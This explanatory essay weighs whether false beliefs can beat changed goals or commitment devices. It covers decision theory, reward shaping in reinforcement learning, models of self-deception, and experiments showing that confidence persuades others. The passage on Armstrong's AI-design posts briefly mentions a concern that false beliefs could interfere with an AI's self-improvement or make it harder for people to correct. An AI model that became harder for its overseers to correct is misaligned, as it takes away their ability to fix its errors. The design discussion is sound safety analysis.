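The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, they fit expected utility theory with exactly one set of probabilities. But his result assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) discusses the infinitely many other ways to represent the same preferences if utility can depend on the state or the act.

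In an earlier paper, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli reports the prevailing view that choices can reveal a person's beliefs only when the person can influence which state comes about. This fits with why such influence makes it harder to substitute a change of goals for a change of beliefs, since two people who make the same bets may differ in how hard they would work to change the result. Baccelli argues that choices may reveal beliefs even without such influence.

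Financial economists often make this substitution deliberately when they price assets with "risk-neutral" probabilities. These exaggerate the chance of bad times to reflect that people value extra money more when times are bad. Economists can use the exaggerated figures without believing them.

### Copying the bad choices too

If the new goals lead to all the same choices as a false belief, they also lead to the same mistakes. The person with accurate beliefs who values winning at 20 and losing at −3 accepts a bet that is worth −1.2 by her original goals. If the founder values success at 140 and failure at −14 in all her business decisions, she will later start ventures that are bad bets by her original goals.

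Changing her goals directly is better only if she can confine the change to one decision. She could decide that this company is worth attempting, and still judge later ventures, or a loan secured on her house, by her original goals. A belief is harder to confine, because her other decisions rely on the same estimate. The equivalence therefore shows only that changing goals and changing beliefs are equally good or bad if they apply equally widely.

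In the discussion of Armstrong's posts, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why Armstrong altered utilities instead of probabilities. A commenter under *Utility vs Probability* argued that if two systems do the same thing in every case, it is very unlikely that one is safe and the other dangerous.

Altering an AI's utilities felt safer to Armstrong because earlier proposals for giving an AI false beliefs had all seemed to fail. Armstrong also suggested that changing one probability requires adjusting many related ones to keep them consistent, whereas a change in utility is consistent automatically. The commenter replied that the standard adjustment, doubling the probability of every world in which X is true and then rescaling, keeps everything consistent, just as observing evidence for X does. In *Utility, probability and false beliefs*, Armstrong still preferred to leave the probabilities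 accurate, but conceded that the choice was arguably "a matter of taste" for the agent that shifts its odds once and then learns normally.

The objection is correct for two systems that nobody ever modifies. But if someone later resets both bettors' goals to the original payoffs of 10 and −4, the one with accurate beliefs will decline the bet, while the one who believes in a 40% chance will still take it. Some of Armstrong's remaining reasons also involve later changes, such as the possibility that false beliefs would interfere with a system's attempts to improve itself or make it harder for people to correct. People's goals also change, and they use their beliefs for more than their own choices. For example, the founder will give a friend a better answer about how often companies like hers succeed if her beliefs are accurate.

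### Wrong probabilities in real minds

In *Why can't we use wrong probabilities in real life?*, Thomas Kwa considers whether people could use the substitution for their own comfort. If a startup had a 10% chance of making $9 billion, Kwa would feel more comfortable believing that it had a 90% chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is $0.9 billion either way, so someone maximising it might seem free to choose the more comforting belief.

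Kwa objects that evidence affects the two descriptions differently. Suppose the founder gets news that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed as if it will fail. A true probability of 10% rises to about 18%, and the expected profit nearly doubles, to $1.64 billion. A believed probability of 90% rises only to about 95%. To get the right expected profit from a $1 billion prize, she would have to believe her chance of success was 164%.

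This is consistent with the earlier result that the weights survive new evidence, because Kwa's example changes only the value of success. A complete substitution also has to change the value of her alternatives. If she could take a salaried job instead, she would have to value it at a ninth of its usual worth in cases where the startup would have succeeded, and at nine times its usual worth in cases where it would have failed. The good news would then affect her choice exactly as it should. But it is hard to imagine anyone valuing a job this way or keeping track of the figures.

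Kwa also points out that people have limited models of the world, so changing one probability changes others. To feel 90% sure her startup will succeed, for example, a founder may have to overrate her own skill, which will affect what she does if it fails. Kwa's remaining reason is that, although many combinations of probability and utility lead to the right choice, we know of no better way to reach one than to get the probabilities and utilities right separately. The founder can check a 10% probability of success by seeing how many similar startups succeed, but she has no such check on a number that combines that probability with how much she wants to succeed.

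The forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* raises the possibility that the separation between beliefs and values is an accident of human evolution. A partial answer is that a mind that didn't separate them would find it harder to learn from its mistakes, even if it could make good choices.

A reader objected to Kwa's example on different grounds. The reader argued that once someone has about $10 million, more money adds very little to her life, so a 90% chance of $1 billion is much better than a 10% chance of $9 billion. If so, her preference for the first description may reflect what she wants, and she would be fooling herself by treating the two as equal.

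### When free information can't hurt

People who protect a comforting belief often avoid evidence that might disturb it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, a person who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes several forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

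If a person chooses now, she has to pick one action and take its average result over everything the evidence might have shown. If she looks first, she can pick the best action for each possible finding. For possible findings E₁, E₂ and so on, and actions A₁, A₂ and so on, the theorem is:

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

The left side can't be smaller, because after looking she can still take the action she would have chosen without looking. It is larger unless the same action is best whatever the evidence shows.

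Suppose a person can take a free test that is right 80% of the time before deciding on the bet that pays 10 or loses 4. With accurate beliefs and no test, she declines and gets 0. The test points to X 32% of the time. X then has a 50% chance, so the bet is worth an expected 3. If she bets only in those cases, her expected gain is 0.96.

The overconfident person gains even more from the test. Without it, she takes a bet that is really worth −1.2. If she takes the test, she too bets only when it points to X, so she also gets 0.96. She would want the test even without knowing that she is overconfident, because by her own probabilities it raises her expected gain from 1.6 to about 2.7. Overconfidence alone therefore gives her no reason to avoid evidence.

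Free information can, by contrast, make the founder with the 50% rule worse off. If she is about to start her company because she believes it has a 70% chance of success, and then finds reliable figures that point to 35%, she stays in her job and misses a good bet. This can happen only because her rule prevents her from maximising expected utility after she learns something, which Good's theorem assumes she will do.

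The theorem also assumes that the person will revise her probabilities correctly, and that learning the answer won't change what any action is worth to her. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who is about to read a crime novel for the suspense. If she first finds out who the villain is, she spoils the book and reads a biography instead, which she enjoys less than she would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel. A patient who would be frightened by a test result that can't affect her treatment is in a similar position.

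The theorem can also fail when someone else has predicted what the person will do. In another of Schwarz's cases, a woman has to take either a black box or a white one, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if he expected her to look, and $2 in the white box if he didn't. Before deciding whether to look, she thinks the two predictions equally likely, so she values the black box at 50 cents and the white box at $1. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box. If she looks, she will conclude that he expected it and take the black box. So she prefers not to look, even though looking is free. This reasoning assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about, and looking can't change what is already in the boxes.

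Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that Good's theorem may be false. They think the right advice is to make one's action depend on the answer to a question, and that looking for the answer before acting is rational only when it is a way of doing this.

### Optimistic estimates and extra rewards in learning programs

Computer science provides another exact equivalence, and here the optimism can be useful. A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Many of these programs keep a "Q-value" for each action in each situation, which is an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there. Programmers can often speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, a technique called shaping.

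Badly chosen extra rewards can lead a program away from its real task. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell avoided this by giving each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. A program can't gain from these extra rewards by going round in circles, and they don't change which behaviour is best.

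*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that inflated starting estimates have the same effect as the extra rewards. One program receives the extra rewards, and another receives none but starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s) in each situation s. If the two programs have the same experiences and learn at the same rate, each experience changes their estimates by the same amount.

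Suppose both programs move from a situation with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 10. They receive no ordinary reward, γ is 0.9, and each program moves its estimate halfway towards the new result. The first program's estimates all start at 0. It receives an extra reward of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so its estimate rises by 3.5. The second program's estimate starts at 2, and it reaches a situation it values at 10, or 9 after discounting. This is 7 more than its estimate, so that estimate also rises by 3.5.

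The second program's Q-values remain higher, but by the same amount for every action available in a given situation. If the programs choose based on the differences between Q-values, as almost all such programs do, the extra amount cancels out, and the two programs are equally likely to choose any given action.

The inflated Q-values act as false beliefs about future reward, and the extra rewards act as a change of goals. Unlike the founder's reweighted utilities, neither has to make the program's final choices worse, because experience corrects the inflated estimates and the extra rewards don't change which behaviour is best. Optimism can also help the program explore. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which a program has to find a goal. If its starting estimates are too low, the time it needs may grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions. If they are optimistic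 and actions have predictable effects, the time grows much more slowly, only polynomially.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes some limits on the equivalence. The potential must be zero wherever a task ends, or the extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. If the potential changes over time, the best behaviour stays the same, but no simple change to the starting estimates will reproduce the way the program learns. When a neural network produces the estimates, programmers may find it hard to set the starting values, which makes extra rewards more practical.

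More optimism isn't always better. Müller and Kudenko tested programs on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each square as its potential. Programs whose Q-values all started at 1, or all at −1, had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. Those that started at 0 learned quickly, although their performance took longer to stabilise.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, prove that one learning algorithm has a better performance guarantee if its potentials are optimistic within limits, with each at least as high as the situation's true value but no higher than the maximum possible reward. In their example of a robot learning to walk, an unstable position has a true value of 5.0 and a stable one 5.5. Their method gives potentials of 9.0 and 9.5, which are both 4 too high but still favour the stable position. Estimates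 based on a more capable robot give 10 for both positions, so they don't encourage the learner to stay stable.

They found the same problem in simulated mazes with wind and lava. Some of the potentials they tested came from agents that could sense the wind and took a risky route only when the air was still. The learner couldn't sense the wind, so these potentials drew it towards a route where it was repeatedly punished, and it learned more slowly.

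## The case for false beliefs in minds with limited self-control

A programmer can make a learning program try harder by adding an extra reward. People can't edit their own goals and rules this way. The impatient student who rests on Monday despite Sunday's resolution can't just adopt a better rule, but she may be able to dwell on her best marks until she feels likely to pass, and then sit down to work. If that is the only change she can make, knowing that a better-designed mind would not need it doesn't help her.

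The appeal to limited self-control is the most promising defence of false beliefs that help only by changing their holder's own choices. Its proponents can accept Pinker's argument about design and deny only that people always have the choice.

### What might rule out the better design

According to McKay and Efferson, a biased belief can be adaptive only if something prevents people from forming accurate ones. Besides the brain's energy needs, they suggest that the mind may be limited by using the same general machinery for many tasks. Improving that machinery for one task could make it worse at another, so the best compromise might leave some beliefs inaccurate. They point out that this fits badly with the common assumption in evolutionary psychology that the mind consists of specialised parts, because selection could then improve each part separately.

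Johnson and colleagues give a longer list of possible constraints. Animals often lack information about how likely and how harmful each mistake is, and combining several such quantities takes effort and introduces new errors. Compared with a careful policy, a biased belief might also have used less energy, allowed faster responses, or been easier for evolution to produce from existing traits. Finally, selection keeps only changes that help straight away, so a biased belief will stay if every path from it to a better rule leads through something worse than the bias.

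These are reasons a false belief could have evolved, but they don't show that any particular one did. Some of them support simple rules as much as false beliefs. For example, "look both ways before crossing" is quick to apply and needs no calculation. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) argue that many apparent biases may come from rules that suit natural environments, where conditions vary from place to place and present conditions help to predict future ones. Such rules can look irrational in a simplified experiment.

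Simulations in Rollwage and Fleming (2021), *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, show a bias helping because of a constraint. The simulated agents had to work out which of two states the world was in. Each saw one noisy piece of evidence, made a provisional choice, saw a second piece and then made a final choice. An unbiased agent weighted both pieces by their reliability. An agent with confirmation bias gave the second piece extra weight if it supported the provisional choice and less if it didn't. At full strength, the bias meant counting supporting evidence twice and ignoring opposing evidence, and accuracy fell from 85% to about 77%.

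Another agent's bias grew with its confidence in its provisional choice, from none at 50% confidence to half the full bias at 75% and the full bias at 100%. When its confidence came from the same evidence as its choice, it did at best about as well as the unbiased agent. But when its confidence also drew on partly separate information, its share of correct decisions was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than the unbiased agent's. It was then confident mainly when it was right, so most of the evidence it discounted was misleading.

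The unbiased agent could not use that separate information. An agent that combined all the evidence correctly would do at least as well as either the biased or the unbiased agent, so the bias helped only because the simulated mind had no other way to use the extra information in its final choice. This fits McKay and Efferson's condition. But the benefit was greater accuracy, so the simulations don't show that false beliefs are useful.

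All these constraints affect how a mind forms accurate beliefs or good rules. The student's difficulty comes later, because she already has an accurate belief but can't get herself to act on it.

### A belief that makes up for impatience

Suppose an evening's revision takes the student 1 unit of effort today and has a 0.5 probability of bringing her a benefit of 3 units tomorrow. She is impatient, so at any moment she counts everything in the future at half its value.

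On Sunday, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so she halves both. The expected benefit of 1.5 is still larger than the effort of 1, and she wants to do the work. On Monday evening the effort is immediate, so she halves only the benefit. It now feels worth 0.75, which is less than the effort, so she rests.

| | How much the benefit feels worth | Net cost of working instead of resting | Does she favour working? |
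|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, believing 0.5 (before halving both) | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Monday, believing 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | No |
| Monday, believing 0.7 | 1.05 | 1 | Yes |
| Monday, believing 0.5, with a deposit of 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.7 | Yes |

On Monday she will work only if she thinks her chance is above two-thirds. If she convinces herself that it is 0.7, she works and gets an expected gain of 0.5 that she would otherwise have missed.

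A deposit gets the same result with an accurate belief. On Sunday, she could give a friend something worth slightly more than 0.25 to her, which the friend keeps if she doesn't revise. On Monday, she still counts revising as a loss of 0.25, but resting would now lose her slightly more. This deposit is large enough only if she would lose it immediately. If the friend waited until Tuesday to claim it, on Monday she would halve that loss too, so the deposit would have to be worth more than 0.5.

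This example follows Bénabou and Tirole's model of impatience. They calculate how much a person should overrate herself if her later self would believe whatever she was told. She should divide the true probability by the impatience factor, which for this student means doubling it. Suppose her true chance is 0.3, so the work is worth 0.9, and the effort it takes varies from evening to evening. If she believes her chance is 0.6, she will work on exactly the evenings when the effort is below 0.9. If she believes it is 0.9, she will also work on evenings when the effort is between 0.9 and 1.35, which is more than the work is worth. A moderate illusion is therefore best, and more impatient people need a larger one.

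A pessimistic false belief can also be useful. If a good student can pass with little work, believing that she is good will tempt her to do little. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why students attribute their earlier good marks to luck, and why a dieter who has lost weight may decide that he looks fatter than ever. People who just enjoyed thinking well of themselves would have no such reason to play down their successes. Bénabou and Tirole therefore suggest testing their theory by comparing tasks in which ability makes effort more worthwhile with tasks in which it makes effort less necessary.

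### Avoiding bad news and forgetting it

An impatient person can sometimes get the same benefit by staying ignorant, without believing anything false. Suppose the student's chance is either 0.5 or 0.9, and she has no idea which. Her estimate is 0.7, so she works, and her expected gain is 1.1. If she took a test that revealed her chance, she would work only if it was 0.9. She would then gain 1.7 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.85, which is 0.25 less than she would expect without the test.

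Ignorance is more dangerous if her chance of success might be very low. Suppose her chance is 0.9 with probability three in four and 0.1 with probability one in four. Her estimate is again 0.7, but now the test would raise her expected gain from 1.1 to about 1.28, because it could save her from work that was very likely to fail.

Bénabou and Tirole think this trade-off helps explain self-handicapping. In some experiments, people with fragile self-confidence who were about to take an intelligence test chose to take a drug that would impair their performance. They would then learn little about their ability from a poor score. Bénabou and Tirole also prove that if one person would rather not know her ability, anyone who starts out more self-confident will feel the same, because they have more to lose.

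People can't always avoid bad news, but they can make themselves less likely to remember it. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person does this by not going over the news, staying away from reminders, or finding fault with whoever delivered it. But she knows she does this, so if she can't recall any bad news, she has to ask herself whether there was none or she has forgotten it.

Suppose the student gets bad news half the time, and her chance is 0.5 when she does and 0.9 when she doesn't. If she always forgets bad news, then on Monday she can conclude only that her chance is 0.7. That is enough to make her work in both cases, so forgetting helps. Her confidence is 0.2 too high after bad news and 0.2 too low otherwise, so it is accurate on average. Bénabou and Tirole show that self-deceivers who reason this way can't be overconfident on average, although most of them can be overconfident if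 a minority underrate themselves by more.

Suppose bad news comes three times out of four. If she always forgets it, she will put her chance at 0.6 and never work, even when there was no bad news and her chance was 0.9. If she always remembered bad news, she would gain 1.7 in those cases. But she would find this hard to keep up, because once she trusted her memory, she could get herself to work after bad news by forgetting it. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can therefore keep deceiving themselves even when they would be better off if they could commit to never doing it.

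How often self-deception helps depends on how much effort tasks require. If every amount of effort within a range is equally likely, Bénabou and Tirole find that a person who represses all bad news is always worse off than one who remembers it. Repression does better only if demanding tasks are rare enough. For someone who gives future costs and benefits half the weight of present ones, each level of effort has to be more than eight times as common as the level twice as high. The model explains why self-deception can be useful to an impatient person, but doesn't imply that it usually is.

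### What the other remedies require

Bénabou and Tirole note that their self-deceiver has a reason to tamper with her memory only because she can't commit herself to working later. The case for false beliefs therefore depends on whether there is a better remedy that she could use without the self-control she lacks.

If she works, she gets the deposit back and loses only the effort of arranging it, but she forfeits it even if she has a good reason to stop. Suppose she learns on Monday that her chance is only 0.1. With a deposit of 0.3, she rests and loses 0.3. If she had instead talked herself into believing her chance was 0.7 and dismissed the news, she would have worked, at an expected loss of 0.7. The deposit helps only if her friend won't return it on request. She needs no willpower on Monday, but arranging the deposit takes some on Sunday. Since she halves Monday's expected gain of 0.5,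 she will arrange it only if doing so takes less than 0.25 of effort.

Deadlines help with a different problem, procrastination. In the example, the student would rather never revise than revise tonight, so a deadline alone would not get her to revise. But suppose the benefit were 5 instead of 3. If she had to work now or never, the benefit would feel worth 1.25 and she would work, for a gain of 0.25. If she can wait until Tuesday, she values Tuesday's work at half of (2.5 − 1), or 0.75, so she puts it off, and on Tuesday she makes the same calculation about Wednesday. A deadline prevents this as long as someone else enforces it. Some people choose such restrictions for themselves, including deadlines for their own work and savings accounts that limit withdrawals. The drawback is that a deadline is just as strict if she falls ill.

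An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, links a cue to an action, as in "if I have finished dinner, then I will open my notes". Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the cue comes to trigger the action, which gives the situation control over starting it. According to *Action and Coping Planning for Health Behaviour Change* (2026), a Cochrane review of 266 randomised trials, such planning is simple to deliver and inexpensive.

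If-then plans work, but the effects are smaller than early research suggested. Researchers measure them by d, the difference between the average results of people with and without a plan, in standard deviations. A 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies put d at 0.65. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran and Listrom, 2025), the latest large meta-analysis, covers 642 tests and reports effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The average was 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour, according to The Behavioral Scientist's online guide *implementation intentions*. An effect of 0.27 means a typical person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026), which combines 42 studies of 12,957 children, also reports a small-to-medium effect.

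It is less clear whether these plans replace willpower. The student doesn't need willpower if the cue makes her open her notes before she thinks, but if she stops to think, she again compares 0.75 with 1 and goes back to the sofa. Sheeran and Listrom found larger effects when people rehearsed their plans and when they were highly motivated to reach the goal. The plans may therefore help people who forget to start, or miss the moment, more than people who would rather not start.

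She could also make the work more enjoyable, perhaps by revising with a friend. An extra 0.25 of enjoyment on Monday evening would be enough. Unlike a deposit, the enjoyment is itself a benefit. But revising with a friend can also change what she does, since they might spend the evening talking instead.

| Remedy | Main cost | Can she undo it? | Willpower needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Mistakes in other decisions that use the belief | Not easily, since she thinks it is true | None on the night, if she really believes it |
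| Deposit | Lost if she has good reason to stop | Only if the holder lets her | Some in advance, to arrange it |
| Deadline | No allowance for bad luck | Only if the enforcer lets her | Some in advance, and none for postponing |
| If-then plan | Very little | Yes, at any time | Possibly some, if she stops to think |
| More enjoyable work | May draw her away from the useful parts | Usually | Little, once the work is enjoyable |

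The student has several alternatives, so impatience alone doesn't show that she needs a false belief. The case for one is stronger if nobody will hold her deposit or enforce her deadline, and if planning hasn't worked for her.

### Soares's "Dark Arts"

In *Dark Arts of Rationality*, a LessWrong essay, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2014) drew on his own experience to defend false beliefs. His premise was that people don't directly control their motivation, so the methods that get them working may look irrational. He described three techniques, one of which changes goals instead of beliefs.

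Soares called this modifying one's terminal goals, the things a person does for their own sake. He imagined a young woman who wants to be a rock star and can succeed only by making good music. While she practises for the sake of fame, she cuts corners and writes shallow songs. If she comes to love making music for its own sake, she plays in every spare hour and the songs improve, which gives her a better chance of fame. To show that such a change can be rational, Soares imagined a powerful being that offers to achieve one of your goals if you replace it with another that will take less time and effort than the original would have. Accepting is rational, because you get what you wanted and have more time left for everything else.

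The rock star needs no false belief, so her case supports direct change. But Soares said he had largely refrained from changing his own goals and often used "intentional compartmentalization", treating something as true in one part of the mind while knowing better in another. He thought it moderately likely that he could eventually understand any idea another human had understood, but when he was badly out of his depth, he treated this as certain. While studying, he also told himself that his willpower did not run out, although he thought it did. This absolute version worked better for him than the more accurate "my willpower is not depleted yet". He wrote that he never fully believed these things, and he advised readers to check them regularly against their real beliefs.

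Soares's third technique, "willful inconsistency", was making himself feel that something was true while consciously rejecting it. He had decided to specialise in preventing a disaster from advanced AI, which he thought was probably decades away and only one of several serious threats. He found it hard to give everything to one uncertain problem among many, so he cultivated a gut feeling that disaster was 15 years away. He called this an extraordinarily good motivator, but he warned of guilt and intense stress and did not recommend it to others.

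A commenter called jimmy accepted that the techniques worked but not that they required false beliefs. jimmy attributed the benefits to where a person directs her attention. A musician who practises for fame keeps checking whether she is closer to it, sees no progress from one evening to the next, and loses heart. She could instead give the music her full attention while remembering why she is doing it. Similarly, someone who tells himself that he can't fail may really need to stop thinking about failure, which he can do by accepting that it might happen. jimmy's wrestling coach said that nobody could win without believing they would. jimmy instead went into matches accepting defeat, concentrated on winning anyway, and won a few that no one had thought possible to win. A wrestler who relied on the coach's advice could lose his confidence as soon as a match began badly.

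Jimmy also warned that people who settle for a useful falsehood stop asking why it is useful. A friend who had learned self-hypnosis from jimmy used it to numb a sprained ankle, kept running and regretted it, because she had needed the pain as a warning.

Soares replied that fear of failure was not his problem, and that the false beliefs gave him motivation he couldn't get any other way. He later disclaimed the essay in a note at the top, blaming his lack of skill at the time and saying that people can get all the same benefits "without once compromising your epistemics". He doesn't explain how in the note, and both sides of the exchange relied on personal experience. If jimmy is right, directing attention is one more form of direct change, but it is a skill, and someone who hasn't learned it might still do better with a false belief than with nothing.

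### Ainslie's view that self-deception usually serves temptation

In Soares's essay and in Bénabou and Tirole's main model, people deceive themselves for the sake of their long-term goals. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues in *If belief is a behavior, what controls it?* (1997) that self-deception usually works against those goals. He thinks it usually happens when a false belief is more rewarding than an objective one in the short run but less rewarding in the long run. People therefore make rules for testing their beliefs against reality to protect their long-term interests, but their short-term interests motivate them to evade those rules.

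On Monday evening, the student could convince herself that revision gives her a 0.7 chance, but then she would have to work. It would be more comfortable to decide that the chance is only 0.3. The work would then be worth 0.9, less than the effort, and she could rest without going against her plan. A commenter on Soares's essay described something similar about dieting. He would suddenly "forget" his diet, or find that he couldn't concentrate without more food. He made progress when he decided that his mind was creating many of these problems to get food.

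False beliefs are especially harmful on Ainslie's account because he thinks self-control depends on seeing accurately what each choice implies about later ones. Ainslie (2012), in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, argues that a good theory has to explain how people resist a temptation while paying full attention to it. His explanation is that people adopt personal rules and treat each choice as a test of whether they will keep to the rule in future. The student's figures show how this can work. Tonight's revision feels like a loss of 0.25, but on Monday she values each later evening of revision at half of 1.5 − 1, which is a gain of 0.25. If she expects that resting tonight would lead her to rest on two later evenings as well, working tonight is worth −0.25 + 0.50, so she works without needing a deposit or an inflated estimate.

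The rule fails if she can persuade herself that tonight doesn't count. Ainslie (1992), in *Picoeconomics*, describes a dieter who could make an exception for a major holiday, for a host who might take offence, for food that would go to waste, or "just this once". Some exceptions are harmless because they are rare and easy to tell apart from the others. But a person can nearly always find a principle that excuses the present case, and if she accepts every such excuse, she will stop expecting to keep the rule. Ainslie therefore thinks people do best with rules that have an obvious boundary, such as never drinking, because they can't move it a little at a time.

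In *Picoeconomics*, Ainslie writes that people may deceive themselves, by repressing or misreading information, to keep a temptation out of mind as well as for short-term comfort. He also discusses alcoholics who follow the advice of Alcoholics Anonymous to regard themselves as helpless against alcohol. He says "helpless" is not quite accurate, because they are still using willpower when they abstain. But they can't rely on flexible rules such as stopping after two drinks, and that may be all they need to believe to avoid the first one.

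Neither side has shown how often self-deception serves long-term goals and how often it serves temptation. In a later survey, Bénabou and Tirole argue that motivated beliefs depend on what people stand to gain or lose by holding them, and how much, and that experimenters can vary these stakes. Researchers could test whether self-deception serves goals or temptation by asking people for the same estimate when they make a plan and again when they have to act on it. If people deceive themselves in order to keep working, their estimates of what the work will achieve should stay the same or rise as the effort approaches. If Ainslie is right, the estimates should fall just when a low one would give people an excuse to stop.

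## The case that false beliefs pay because other people respond to them

The student could replace her false belief with a deposit, a deadline or a study partner because only her own behaviour had to change. The overconfident job applicant's benefit, however, depends on the interviewer's decision.

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. A liar has to keep the truth in mind while saying something else, and his voice or face may give him away. Someone who believes his own story doesn't run this risk. Von Hippel and Trivers later added that self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of lying, and that people who discover the falsehood may punish them less because it wasn't deliberate.

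Pinker's exception for deception does not cover optimism that only motivates the optimist. Von Hippel and Trivers replied in 2011 that confidence and optimism are social signals. Investors, job candidates and competitors can notice and respond to the founder's optimism, even if it seems private. Both sides therefore accept that an audience changes the argument, because it may react to signs of what a person believes as well as to what she does. They disagree about how much of people's overconfidence has an audience.

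If Trivers is right, people should become more confident when they have someone to persuade, and the extra confidence should make them more persuasive. It should also work better than pretending to be confident, because otherwise nobody would need the false belief.

### Experiments on confidence and persuasion

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the first two predictions with 288 people in Munich. Everyone took a ten-minute intelligence test in an anonymous group of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by persuading "employers", in short face-to-face interviews, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and an honest estimate gave them the best chance of winning €3.

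Participants who expected to persuade someone put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, and the others put theirs at 57.8%. Exactly half of all participants were in the top two, so both groups were overconfident, the first more than the second. The evidence for this difference was weak, and the difference was not statistically significant without one very pessimistic person in the second group. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

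Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether confidence persuades by varying contestants' confidence independently of their ability and personality. They gave each contestant a hint, right only 75% of the time, about whether they were in the top two. A computer drew a ball from an urn of 20, of which 15 were black if the contestant was in the top two and 5 if not. Among contestants who had done equally well, those whose ball happened to be black became more confident.

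Each contestant then spoke one sentence to each of four employers, stating a percentage chance of being in the top two. The employers had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language, and could win €10 for judging accurately. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 points.

Together, these results suggest that the benefit of self-deception was small. If the prospect of an interview adds 4 to 6 points of confidence, and each point adds about a third of a point to an employer's estimate, that estimate rises by only one or two points, though this could still decide a close contest.

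A later experiment by Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern. Participants were more likely to overestimate their performance if they expected to persuade others. When they could look for information about how they had done, they searched in a way that brought them more flattering feedback, and the resulting confidence made them more persuasive. The effect on confidence, measured in standard deviations, was only about a third as large as in Munich. These participants communicated only in writing, so their confidence must have affected others through what they wrote rather than through their faces or voices.

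Outside the laboratory, *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. This fits Trivers's hypothesis, but people could also come to overrate themselves because others overrate them.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

People also come to believe what they have to argue for. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied this in *Self-Persuasion* (2022), with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Any systematic difference in belief between the two sides must therefore have come from the assignment.

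One motion, for example, regretted the introduction of free movement in the European Union. Just before the debate, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's border-free area. Across all motions, the two sides' estimates of such facts differed by about 7 percentage points, and each side leaned towards the answer that helped it. Their estimates of the chance that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms differed by about 6 points. At this stage, the debaters' side had no clear effect on their donations to charities connected with the motion.

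Hearing both sides for an hour did little to bring the debaters together, and the gaps afterwards were still about 5 and 8 points. Schwardmann and colleagues also raised the prize for accurate estimates from €5 to €50, but this had no clear effect. However, the debaters persuaded themselves only about 21% as much, on average, as participants in earlier laboratory studies.

Self-persuasion may have helped debaters, because those whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side received higher scores. But it may also be a by-product of preparation. Debaters came up with more arguments for their own side and seem not to have corrected for searching harder for those arguments. Preparing this way would bias a person's beliefs even if the beliefs didn't help persuade anyone.

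These beliefs can also do harm when the two sides have to reach an agreement. In a 1993 experiment included in Schwardmann and colleagues' review, participants negotiated a settlement in a fictitious court case, and the two sides' predictions of the judge's award differed by about $14,500. A negotiator who overestimates what she would win in court may turn down an offer she should accept. This is a social version of the problem in Pinker's sweater and potted plants examples, since the belief that makes her argue well also distorts her decision about when to settle.

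### Whether an act would work as well

None of these experiments compared a sincere belief with a well-rehearsed act, but the Munich interviews provide some indirect evidence. Contestants could state any number they liked. Among those with the same performance and private confidence, each extra point stated went with an employer's estimate about 0.28 points higher, so boasting seems to have helped. But private confidence kept most of its effect among contestants who stated the same number. Employers responded to something in the confident contestants' manner that the others failed to imitate, even with €15 at stake. This is the best evidence for Trivers's claim that belief has effects pretence can't produce.

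The contestants had no chance to practise, though, and each interview lasted one sentence. A salesperson who gives the same pitch every day can learn to sound sure of it. An applicant can choose to talk about his real strengths, and do so with conviction, while keeping an accurate view of his weaknesses. In a better experiment, some contestants would be coached to act confident without changing their beliefs, then compared with contestants who had drawn a lucky ball.

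The result would also depend on the audience, because a false belief works better than an act only if interviewers can detect pretence but not ability. In a third of the Munich sessions, employers first took a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies, which Schwardmann and van der Weele expected to make sincere confidence more valuable. Taken at face value, the results suggest that these employers ignored confidence and recognised ability, but the estimates are unreliable because very few contestants in these sessions got misleading feedback.

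Someone who only acts confident in a job interview has a clear advantage over someone who has deceived himself, because the actor still knows afterward what he can do and can use that knowledge to decide whether to take the job.

### Overconfidence in contests

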